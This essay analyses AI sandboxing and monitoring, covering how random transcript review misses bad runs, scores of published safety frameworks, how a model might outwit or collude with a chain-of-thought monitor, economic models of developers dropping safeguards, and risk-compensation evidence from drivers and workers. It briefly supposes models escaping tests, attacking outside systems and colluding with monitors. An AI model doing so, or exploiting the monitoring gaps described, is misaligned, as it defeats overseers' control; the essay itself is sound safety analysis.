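People can also read the transcripts of finished runs to look for bad behaviour that the monitor missed. The Forum recommends logs for this, since they can reveal patterns that real-time systems miss and show what classifiers fail to detect. But transcripts are long and reviewers are expensive, so a company might read only a random 5% of them.

Imagine that six of the runs were bad. A random 5% sample has a 95% chance of leaving out any particular one, so the chance that it leaves out all six is

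0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The reviewers would find no bad runs about 74% of the time. If they also failed to recognise half of the bad runs they read, that figure would rise to about 86%. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the six bad runs, the company would have to read about 39% of its transcripts.

If a random 5% sample of 6,000 runs contains no bad runs, that is only weak evidence that there were none among the 6,000. Even if there were six, the sample would miss all of them about three times in four. A clean sample is much better evidence that bad runs aren't common, because if there were 300, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. With containment, though, even a single bad run can matter.

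If bad runs tend to look odd, reviewers can improve their chances of finding them by starting with the most suspicious transcripts, such as those from runs that went on unusually long or contacted an unexpected server. But those transcripts aren't a random sample, so reviewers can't use them to say how many ordinary-looking runs were bad. Reviewing some suspicious transcripts and some chosen at random seems best.

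### What the published frameworks promise

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test logs, but they can read its safety framework to see what evidence it has promised to collect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% if the document didn't mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

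Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. These are the marks that bear most closely on containment:

| What the framework had to contain | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that security measures meet the required standard | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%; the other eight 0–10% |
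| Outside verification of those security measures | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | The other ten 0–10% |
| Checks that safeguards remain effective | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | The other ten 0–23% |
| Assumptions behind protections against loss of control | Google DeepMind, 50% | Meta 25%; the other ten 0–10% |

The security measures in the first two rows only partly overlap with sandboxing. Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" to mean security that stops people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. Amazon got its mark for using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Such a proof is stronger than a configuration check because it rules out whole classes of flaw in the software that enforces the settings. It can't show that the specification was right, or that nobody has connected the proven component to an insecure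 server.

The last row matters most for monitoring. To score well, a company had to state the technical assumptions its protections depend on and justify them with stress tests. One of the rating's examples is the assumption that the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Any monitor that reads the chain of thought relies on something like this. Google DeepMind got its 50% for recognising that such assumptions exist, though it didn't set out which ones each protection needs. This criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score under the published weights, so a company that does badly on it loses very little, even in a rating designed to find such gaps.

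These scores don't show that any developer's sandbox leaks. Stelling and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models, so a company that described a rigorous sandbox test in one would have received no credit for it. They also assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. They describe their criteria as aspirational, and three of them had helped write the risk-management proposal from which the criteria come. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third, as disclosed in the assessment. Some of the documents have changed since the scoring closed. Anthropic, for example, published a new version of its framework in February 2026.

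The low marks do support the narrower complaint that readers of these frameworks usually can't find out what evidence a company would require before relying on a safeguard. They therefore can't tell afterwards whether the company had enough.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a much stronger conclusion from gaps like these. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series that represents only the views of its named authors. These three think artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. They examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, none of which had a process for estimating how likely a safeguard is to fail or how likely a test is to miss a danger. They argue that a company that proceeds without such estimates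 is in effect assuming that whatever it left out is small enough to ignore.

They support this with a close reading of the companies' wording, restoring the qualifications they think are missing. For instance, where Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". Omitting such a qualification is the same mistake as turning "we assume the sandbox has no route to the internet" into "the model has no internet access", though correcting it can look pedantic.

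Collman and colleagues' questions about monitoring are harder to dismiss. In its February 2025 framework, DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the chain of thought as its first protection against a model capable of undermining human control. It said this would stop being enough at some higher level of ability. Collman and colleagues ask how DeepMind would know when a model had reached that level. The model may outwit a weaker monitor or collude with a monitor that is a copy of itself. They also ask what happens after an alert, how quickly, and whether anything monitors the model during training.

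The charge of overconfidence seems about half right. A missing number doesn't prove that a company is confident, since it may be very unsure and not know how to express that in a policy document. But for ordinary sandbox failures, a developer that counts its runs can give an upper bound and state the assumptions behind it, so "we can't quantify this" is a poor excuse. For dangers that nobody has thought of, no number of clean runs would produce an estimate. Collman and colleagues want a number there too, even if it is a guess, which would at least give other people something to dispute.

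Companies have since revised several of the five frameworks, so some of the details are out of date, but the lack of numbers seems to have persisted. In the later assessment by Stelling and colleagues, no company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

### How developers describe their own testing

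According to the Frontier Model Forum's report on safeguards, which mostly describes the practices of its member companies, developers test safeguards both individually and in combination. Individual tests make it easier to find which safeguard is weak, while combined tests can expose failures that no individual test would show, such as the shared failures in the hacking example.

The Forum says combined tests can use internal teams, outside specialists, academic researchers, rewards for people who report flaws, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. It acknowledges some of the drawbacks. Internal teams know the system well but may share their organisation's blind spots, and results depend on how closely the test matches real use. The Forum also mentions System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards in how components interact, but says it is not yet common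 practice.

The Forum's description is reasonable evidence that developers know how to test their safeguards, but weaker evidence that they have tested their sandboxes. Much of it concerns what developers "may" do, and it contains no results. Its examples of tests on single safeguards cover classifiers, detection systems and trained behaviour, and none is specific to sandboxes. Yet the Forum says that sandboxes and permission systems can limit the harm a model is able to do even if other safeguards fail. Because they have to work when everything else has failed, they arguably need better evidence than the other safeguards.

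A published sandbox test could be short and still be useful. It would need to identify the model or people who attacked the sandbox and give the number of attempts, the length of each, the tools the attackers had, and how the company would have detected a success. An outsider could then work out an upper bound on the attackers' success rate and judge how far it applies to the next model.

The Forum also says layered safeguards give developers flexibility, so a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer access restrictions. By the same reasoning, a stronger sandbox could justify less monitoring or safety training, but a few hundred clean runs with last year's model wouldn't show that the sandbox was strong enough.

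## When a safety measure gives a developer reason to take less care

The more a developer trusts its sandbox, the less it expects to gain from any other safeguard. If escapes almost never happen, a monitor will rarely have one to catch. A developer can reason this way without being careless, and if it is right about the sandbox, it may save money with no loss of safety. If it is wrong, it can end up less safe than it would have been with no sandbox. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how.

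### Trading the sandbox for other safeguards

Let q be the probability, in the developer's opinion, that containment fails during a run. Let L be the loss if it fails and nothing else prevents the harm. The developer can buy an amount x of other safeguards at a cost of c per unit. Suppose each unit removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, so that x units multiply the risk by e^(−x). One unit then leaves about 37% of the risk, and two leave about 14%. The developer wants to keep its spending plus its expected loss as low as possible:

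cx + qL × e^(−x)

It should keep buying until another unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when c = qL × e^(−x). Solving for x gives

x = ln(qL/c)

as long as qL is greater than c. Otherwise even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the developer buys none.

The developer believes the remaining risk is q × e^(−x). At the best choice of x, this equals c/L, which does not depend on q. The developer therefore accepts the same risk however good it thinks its containment is, and takes the whole benefit of better containment as savings on other safeguards.

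Now let L be 1,000 and c be 1. Without containment (q = 1), the developer buys 6.9 units of other safeguards and the risk is 0.001. Then it installs a sandbox that it believes fails 1 time in 100. It cuts its other safeguards to 2.3 units, which let through a tenth of the danger, and calculates that the risk is still 0.001. But if the sandbox really fails 1 time in 10, the risk is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

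or ten times the risk without a sandbox. Had the developer kept all 6.9 units, the same leaky sandbox would have reduced the risk to 0.0001.

The mistake also leaves the developer worse off. Its spending plus its true expected loss rises from 7.9 without the sandbox to 12.3 with it, so it would have been wise to test the sandbox before cutting anything.

This problem ends when containment is very strong. Once q is below 0.001, the developer has no other safeguards left to cut, so any further improvement in containment makes the run safer.

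### A different assumption gives a different answer

The result depends on the assumption that every unit works as well as the last. Real safeguards probably become less effective as a developer adds more of them, since a second monitor will mostly catch the same escapes as the first. Suppose instead that x units divide the risk by 1 + x, so the first unit halves it and the second brings it down to a third. The developer now minimises cx + qL/(1 + x), and its best choice satisfies

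1 + x = √(qL/c)

The risk it expects is √(qc/L), which does fall as containment improves.

| Situation | Risk if every unit works equally well | Risk if extra units work less well |
|---|---|---|
| No containment | 0.001 | 0.0316 |
| Containment fails 1 time in 100, as the developer believes | 0.001 | 0.00316 |
| Containment fails 1 time in 10, as the developer believes | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Developer believes 1 in 100, but the truth is 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.0316 |

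In the second version, the developer faces the same risk with the misjudged sandbox as with no sandbox. If the sandbox were as good as the developer believes, it would cut the risk to a tenth.

The two columns differ because the developer cuts back its other safeguards by different amounts. In both, it thinks the sandbox makes the run 100 times safer, when it really makes it 10 times safer. In the first column it lets its other safeguards become 100 times weaker, and in the second, 10 times weaker. Algebra can't show which is closer to what an AI company would do, although studies of drivers and workers give some idea of how people respond to safety measures.

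The model also assumes that a developer can adjust safeguards by small amounts, but a monitor is usually either on or off. Suppose an escape causes a loss of 1,000, and a monitor costs 5 and catches 95% of escapes. If the sandbox fails 1 time in 100, the monitor prevents an expected loss of 9.5, so the developer keeps it and the risk of an uncaught escape is 0.0005. If engineers then improve the sandbox so that it fails 1 time in 200, the monitor prevents an expected loss of only 4.75. The developer drops it, and the risk rises tenfold to 0.005, even though the sandbox improved and the developer judged it correctly.

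### When better containment makes monitoring more valuable

So far we have treated the sandbox and the other safeguards as what economists call substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. Safeguards can also be complements, which make each other more valuable. For example, an alert is more useful when somebody can stop the run in time.

Suppose a model running without a sandbox has a 2 in 100 chance of attacking an outside system, with a loss of 1,000 if nobody stops it. A monitor would detect 90% of attacks, but the model works so fast that staff could act in time after only 10% of the alerts. The monitor then prevents an expected loss of

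0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8

If it costs 5, the developer won't buy it. Now suppose the developer adds a sandbox that sends all the model's traffic through a single gateway. This halves the chance of an attack getting out, and it slows the model down enough for staff to act in time after 80% of the alerts. The monitor now prevents an expected loss of

0.01 × 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2

and is worth buying. Better containment has increased spending on monitoring.

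The sandbox makes alerts more useful but also makes attacks rarer, so it can either strengthen or weaken the case for monitoring. If it had cut the chance of an attack to 1 in 500, the monitor would have prevented a loss of only 1.44, and the developer would not have used it. Developers therefore have more reason to monitor when containment mainly delays escapes than when it supposedly blocks them all. A developer that describes its sandbox as "sealed" presumably means that it blocks every escape. The calculation also assumes that staff stop the run when they can, which they didn't do after OpenAI's scanning alert.

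### Choosing a more capable model

A developer can keep every safeguard and still give up the benefit of a better one, by running a more dangerous model. To see how far this could go, suppose it chooses a level of capability A after people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−A/S), so twice as much safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. Avoiding one is worth A + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the AI system. It therefore maximises

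(A + k) × e^(−A/S)

and the best choice is A = S − k, or zero if S is less than k.

If k is zero, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 37% no matter how much safety work anyone does, because the developer uses all of it to build something more capable. If k is positive, which seems more realistic, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because a developer with little safety work builds nothing, which is perfectly safe, while more safety work makes building worthwhile.

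At some point extra capability stops being useful or costs too much, and the developer no longer gains by trading the additional safety for it. The table uses k = 1 and compares a developer that always wants more capability with one that has no use for more than 3 units.

| Safety work | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe, no limit on useful capability | Same, with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
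| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

With the limit, safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it. Aviation may have followed a similar pattern. Hardly anyone would board an airliner as unreliable as the earliest aeroplanes, so early improvements probably led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight safer, and there was little to gain by flying more recklessly.

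These percentages come from the formula, so they are not forecasts. Developers also take time to respond to safety work, and until they do, it reduces the risk as usual.

Overestimating how well safety work performs makes a catastrophe more likely. If k is zero and the developer thinks safety work is twice as effective as it is, the developer chooses twice as much capability, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 37% to 14%.

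One objection is that a developer can only relax restraint it was exercising. If AI companies are already going as fast as they can, a better sandbox won't speed them up and will only reduce risk. This is a good objection, but it may not apply for long. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. They may not follow through, but a company that does slow down because of danger can speed up again when it thinks the danger has fallen.

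Much safety work consists of finding out how dangerous a system is, which the model also leaves out. A capability evaluation that finds something alarming should make a developer more cautious. It may also reduce disagreement between companies about the danger, which matters because the company that most underestimates it is the most likely to press ahead. Testing a sandbox similarly gives the developer information, whereas merely announcing that it is secure does not.

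### What rivals change

Competition affects how much caution a safety measure can displace. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a risky technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker and safer version, or gamble on the most powerful version it can build. In the model, safety improvements can increase the total risk up to a point and reduce it after that. The turning point comes earlier when the rivals are more hostile, because they take big risks anyway and safer technology tempts them into fewer new ones.

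The effect on developers also depends on the kind of safety measure. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose technology becomes dangerous once it exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. A faster-rising threshold gives the firms more reason to keep pace with it, because they can do so while still growing quickly. They have more reason to race if exceeding the threshold becomes less dangerous.

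Fudenberg and Koh don't model sandboxes, but the distinction carries over fairly naturally. Research that makes more capable models safe to run is like raising the threshold. A sandbox that limits the damage from a model nobody fully understands is more like reducing the danger of going past it, so it gives firms more reason to race. In an earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when the risk is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops. Overconfidence in containment could lead a firm that would have stopped alongside its rival to keep developing regardless. This extends their argument, because the firms in the model know the true risk.

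### The climber's argument

*AI Safety* argues that a safety measure is like chalk for a rock climber who is bound to fall: the climber gets higher first, so the fall is worse. On this argument, the measure only delays an inevitable failure, defined as something that kills at least 10,000 people, and makes it worse. The argument requires neither competition nor a mistake about how well the measure works.

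The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), who make this argument, don't apply it to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead people to make more dangerous scalpels. They also consider several replies to the argument.

Some dispute the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent the failure from ever happening. They argue that safety always depends on people and devices that make mistakes, and that near-perfect control gets harder with each step, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, safety would sometimes fall behind, and the later this first happened, the more powerful the AI would be.

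Others might object that AI could do enough good before the first failure to outweigh it, or that people could learn from the failure. The philosophers think these benefits are too speculative to rely on, and say that if safety measures make one failure worse, they make every later failure worse in the same way. They concede that the answer is less clear if catastrophe is inevitable, because preventing smaller disasters along the way may still be worthwhile.

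The reply closest to containment is mitigation, which means limiting the damage from failures. They doubt that mitigation can keep up with very powerful AI, and they worry that it also changes when failures occur. But they admit that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. A climber with handles to grab may climb higher and still be better off. A sandbox that really limits what a model can reach works like the handles. A sandbox that doesn't, but leads the developer to run a stronger model, is worse than the chalk, because it raises the height of the fall without improving the climber's grip.

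Readers of an online post by Cappelen and colleagues objected that the argument assumes its conclusion and that it overlooks pausing as a safety measure. The objection about pausing is correct, though limited. A pause keeps the climber near the ground, so the argument gives no reason to oppose one. The charge of circularity is a bit too strong, but a rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on the fall being certain. Suppose a fall does damage equal to its height in feet. Without chalk, the climber is sure to fall from 4 feet. With chalk, she has a 95% chance of finishing the climb and a 5% chance of falling from 40 feet, so the expected damage drops from 4 to 2. If her chance of falling with chalk were above 10%, she would be better off without it.

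### A false sense of security

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) looks at how developers and regulators might come to overrate a safety measure. The paper is about alignment, meaning how far an AI system acts as its developer intended, but much of it also applies to containment.

A system can look aligned when it isn't. In one experiment, a robot that was learning to grasp objects put its gripper between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had grasped the object. If a sandbox is poorly monitored, its clean record can mislead people in the same way.

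Techniques that work on current systems can also give people too much confidence about future ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved in strange and hostile ways. Microsoft could apparently have prevented the worst of this with existing training methods, but they suggest it may have been good for the world that it didn't. Like the low fall in the climber's argument, the episode did little harm and was a useful warning, since it made more people aware of alignment problems. A smooth launch might have led people to think that methods which could fail on stronger systems were good enough.

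They also worry about "safety-washing", in which a company does safety work mainly to look responsible. Regulators and the public may believe the publicity even if nobody inside the company does, and may then see less need for rules.

These examples show that people can misjudge a safeguard and that a visible failure can make them more worried. They don't show anyone dropping a precaution because of misplaced confidence, the step that matters most here. Guest and colleagues describe the problem as possible and think it can be managed.

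They recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, since auditors have less incentive to conclude that a product is ready. They also recommend that researchers explain whether a technique will still work on more capable models. In the first model, both steps would bring q closer to the truth. Finally, they want developers to remain able to change or withdraw a system after release. That limits the loss from a bad product launch, but it helps less with an escape during a test, which may be over before anyone notices.

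### When other people bear the harm

In the first model, the developer pays for the whole loss, which is unrealistic. When an AI model breaks out of a test and attacks another company, the developer has saved the cost of the missing safeguards and the other company suffers much of the damage. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because others will bear the loss. Stafford and colleagues distinguish this from risk compensation, where the harm has become less likely but would still fall on the same person.

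Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the loss, so it counts a loss of 100 instead of 1,000. In the first version of the model, it accepts a risk of 0.01 even without a sandbox. If it then installs a sandbox that it believes fails 1 time in 100, its own expected loss is 1, which is no more than the cost of the first unit of other safeguards, so it buys none. If the sandbox really fails 1 time in 10, the risk is 0.1, or 100 times what a developer that bore the whole loss would accept without a sandbox. Moral hazard and misjudging the sandbox each account for a factor of ten.

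Moral hazard can also remove a developer's incentive to test its sandbox. A developer that bears only 1% of the loss would buy no other safeguards whether the sandbox failed 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10. Since the test result wouldn't change what the developer did, it has no financial reason to pay for the test.

Even a developer that knows exactly how well its safeguards work may accept too much risk. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose releasing a system is worth 100 to the developer and 200 to society as a whole, while an accident would cause losses of 1,000 to the developer and 10,000 to society. The developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. A safeguard that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% therefore leads to a release that makes society worse off, whereas one that cuts it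 to 1% would benefit both. Guest and colleagues note that the same problem can arise when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect moral hazard in AI. Many potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, suggests that liability or mandatory insurance could make developers bear more of these costs. Insurance would help only if the premium depended on the developer's precautions, because with a flat premium another party, the insurer, would bear the harm in the developer's place.

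Moral hazard may not be the main reason developers take risks, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing for a commercial prize, each of which counts only part of the danger its speed creates. At the speed Gan assumes, a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over time) by 0.083. Impatience and the uncounted danger would explain why a lab refuses a delay that reduces it by up to 0.0075, and in the model competition for the prize accounts for the rest. That result is partly built in, because Gan sets the strength of the competition at whatever level makes the labs race that fast. The model also leaves out losses to anyone but the labs, so it probably understates moral hazard towards the public. Still, fear of losing plausibly matters a great deal, and in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in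 an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

Gan's model also shows that a safeguard may achieve little if developers can still choose their speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Applying the same limit to every lab on the share of computing power spent on making models more capable would reduce it to 4%. These figures depend on illustrative assumptions, including the 75%.

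Market pressure can also encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses, which compete for customers. The supplier gains from investing in safety even if accidents don't damage its reputation, and competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. This is a counterexample to the idea that companies underinvest in safety whenever someone else suffers the accident. However, the incentive comes from customers, who have reason to care whether the product they buy is safe but much less reason to pay extra for a monitor on a hacking test that takes place months before the product exists.

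## What has been measured in drivers, workers and consumers

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how much less careful people become when something protects them, mostly by studying drivers. They usually estimate how much of a safety device's expected benefit is lost because people change their behaviour. Suppose engineers calculate that a device will cut deaths by 20% if everyone behaves as before. If deaths fall by only 15%, people have offset a quarter of the benefit. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the device, so every estimate relies on a guess at that number, and most disputes are about the guess.

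### Peltzman and the American car

In 1966 the United States began requiring carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices, such as padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested this with American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He projected the pattern from before the rules into the years after them, allowing for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

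The result Peltzman was most confident of was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found more pedestrian deaths and more accidents that damaged property. He thought drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove faster and less carefully.

The weak point is his projection of how many deaths would have occurred without the devices. If deaths would have risen faster than he projected, the devices saved lives that his method couldn't detect. National death rates also combine deaths in regulated cars with deaths on motorcycles, which the car rules didn't cover.

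Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, instead analyzed data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He estimated that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated vehicles were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more. Robertson adjusted for the type and age of the vehicles, but people who own different cars may also drive differently, which is harder to adjust for.

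Other economists reused Peltzman's method. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with better data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981, added factors such as car weight and trucks' share of traffic, and found some offset. The rules seemed to cause some pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far fewer than they prevented among car occupants.

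In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says the debate is now about how large the response is in particular cases. That seems fair, and the theory has held up much better than his estimate of a complete offset.

### Seat belt laws

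Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a clearer test of whether seat belts make drivers reckless, because a driver's belt can't protect people outside the car. Vrolix describes two large studies that found these deaths rose after governments made belts compulsory.

| Study | Car drivers or occupants | Pedestrian deaths | Cyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin: Britain, 1969–1984 | 23% fewer casualties | 7.8% more | 13.4% more |
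| Evans and Graham: 50 American states, 1975–1987 | about 8% fewer deaths | 8.7% more | 14.3% more |

The American increases come from states where the police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else.

These percentages can mislead because far more people die inside cars than outside them. The United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths a year in this period and 5,000 among everyone else. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would be 2,800 fewer deaths, while a 10% rise among everyone else would be 500 more. Even if reckless driving caused all 500, they would offset less than a fifth of the benefit, though the belts would have done nothing to protect those 500 people. Harvey and Durbin left open the possibility that some other change on British roads was the cause.

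A more basic problem is that people tend to buckle up when and where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, using data from every state and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. States passed their laws at different times, for reasons that had more to do with the legislative calendar than with the number of deaths. So when a new law increased belt use, the increase was probably not a response to more dangerous roads.

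In a simple comparison across states, Cohen and Einav found that more pedestrians and cyclists died where more people wore belts. When they compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer of these deaths. When they also used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, they found no statistically significant effect on people outside cars. Garbacz had found little or no offset when he re-estimated Peltzman's model, but he later reported an offset in several studies of belts. Cohen and Einav think those later results probably reflect the same bias as their simple comparison. They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved the lives of 136 car occupants a year.

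A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect. By a rough calculation from their published estimates, extra deaths outside cars would, at the top of the 95% range, cancel between about a fifth and two-fifths of the lives saved inside them, depending on which version of their model is right. A complete offset is therefore ruled out, but a modest one is still possible.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths among people outside cars rose by about 9% in states where the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. They couldn't explain the rise, which vanished in another version, but they doubt that careless driving caused it. They may be right, but the result is a reason to be slightly less confident in their method's assumption that the laws affect deaths only through belt use.

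Recent evidence still shows that seatbelt laws protect people in cars. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2024) added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. It found that the more strictly enforced laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, while the estimated effects of weaker laws were smaller and depended on the method.

ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, however, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear a seat belt drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when they wore one at the researchers' request. Such people are probably the most likely to notice a belt, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect on an ordinary driver.

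### Taxis in Munich

The best evidence for a complete offset comes from a study of anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard and had shown clear advantages in tests. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes. Most studies of cars are weaker because cautious people may choose safer ones, and random assignment removed that problem.

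The two groups had about the same number of crashes, but the types of crash differed. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a report on the project, identifies six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in some conditions.

The accident figures are from 1981 to 1983 and the observations of driving from 1985 and 1986, so the study can't connect a particular habit to a particular crash. Taxi drivers also have an unusually good reason to drive faster when they have better brakes, since a quicker trip leaves time for another fare.

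Later work on anti-lock brakes is mixed. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, observed drivers on real roads and found that those with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster or brake harder than those without. It noted that earlier test-track studies had suggested that they did. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* reports a Purdue University study of five years of accidents in Washington State, which found that anti-lock brakes and airbags didn't reduce accidents or injuries. The researchers blamed more aggressive driving.

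At least some of these disappointing results may have occurred because people used the safety device badly, not because they became more reckless. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many drivers can't get the benefit of the system, perhaps because they don't press the pedal hard enough.

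### A roof with no drop

de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023), in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, describe an experiment that watched behaviour directly. Participants laid asphalt shingles on a real sloping roof while a virtual-reality display made it seem that they were 20 feet above the ground. They did the job under three levels of protection, with additions such as guardrails and a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who slips. With more protection they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. Risk-taking rose by up to 55%.

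That is the highest figure, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. The participants presumably also knew that they couldn't really fall 20 feet, and the experiment measured exposure to danger rather than harm. If the chance of a fatal fall is proportional to exposure, a roofer who takes 55% more risk because of safety equipment is still safer with it as long as it prevents more than about 35% of deaths, as a good harness probably does. But if nobody has anchored the rope, the harness prevents no deaths and the roofer is 55% more likely to die in a fall.

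### Caps, helmets and masks

Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles are meant to protect children, but parents who trust the caps may take less trouble to keep the bottles out of reach. The economist W. Kip Viscusi called this "the lulling effect" in a 1984 paper on child-resistant packaging and the swallowing of aspirin and other painkillers. Poisoning records are indirect evidence for the effect, because they show how many children were poisoned, not what their parents were thinking. Parents may also leave a cap off because it is hard to open, not because they feel safe.

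Studies of whether bicycle helmets lead cyclists to take more risks have had mixed results. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* describes one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with one on. In a third, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't, but that may be because people who ride in heavy traffic have more reason to buy a helmet. The review also cites a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harmful side effect.

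In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which the researchers had mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although it could not have protected them from anything in the tests. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety and made them bolder in general. If so, protection could encourage people to take risks it does not protect them against. But laboratory scores are weak evidence about decisions that people discuss for weeks.

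*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but it concluded that risk compensation was "at best partial". A study from early in the pandemic, cited by de la Garza and colleagues, found instead that people who wore masks outdoors where masks weren't required stayed farther from others than people without masks did.

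The two findings are compatible, since one concerns how people react to someone else's mask and the other compares people who chose to wear a mask with people who didn't. Someone worried about infection will probably both wear a mask and keep their distance. de la Garza and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people who choose a precaution freely tend to add others. They point to pizza-delivery drivers whose goal was to stop completely at 80% or more of intersections. Drivers at one store helped set this goal, and managers at another imposed it. Both groups met it, but the drivers who had helped set it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more. With only one store in each group, any other difference between the stores could explain the result.

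### Whether people keep risk at a target level

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people continually compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept for what they gain. When a road feels safer than this target, they speed up or pay less attention until the perceived risk returns to it. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes this as a closed loop that keeps rates of death and injury steady over time. On this theory, only measures that change the target, such as rewards for driving without accidents, can have a lasting effect on those rates.

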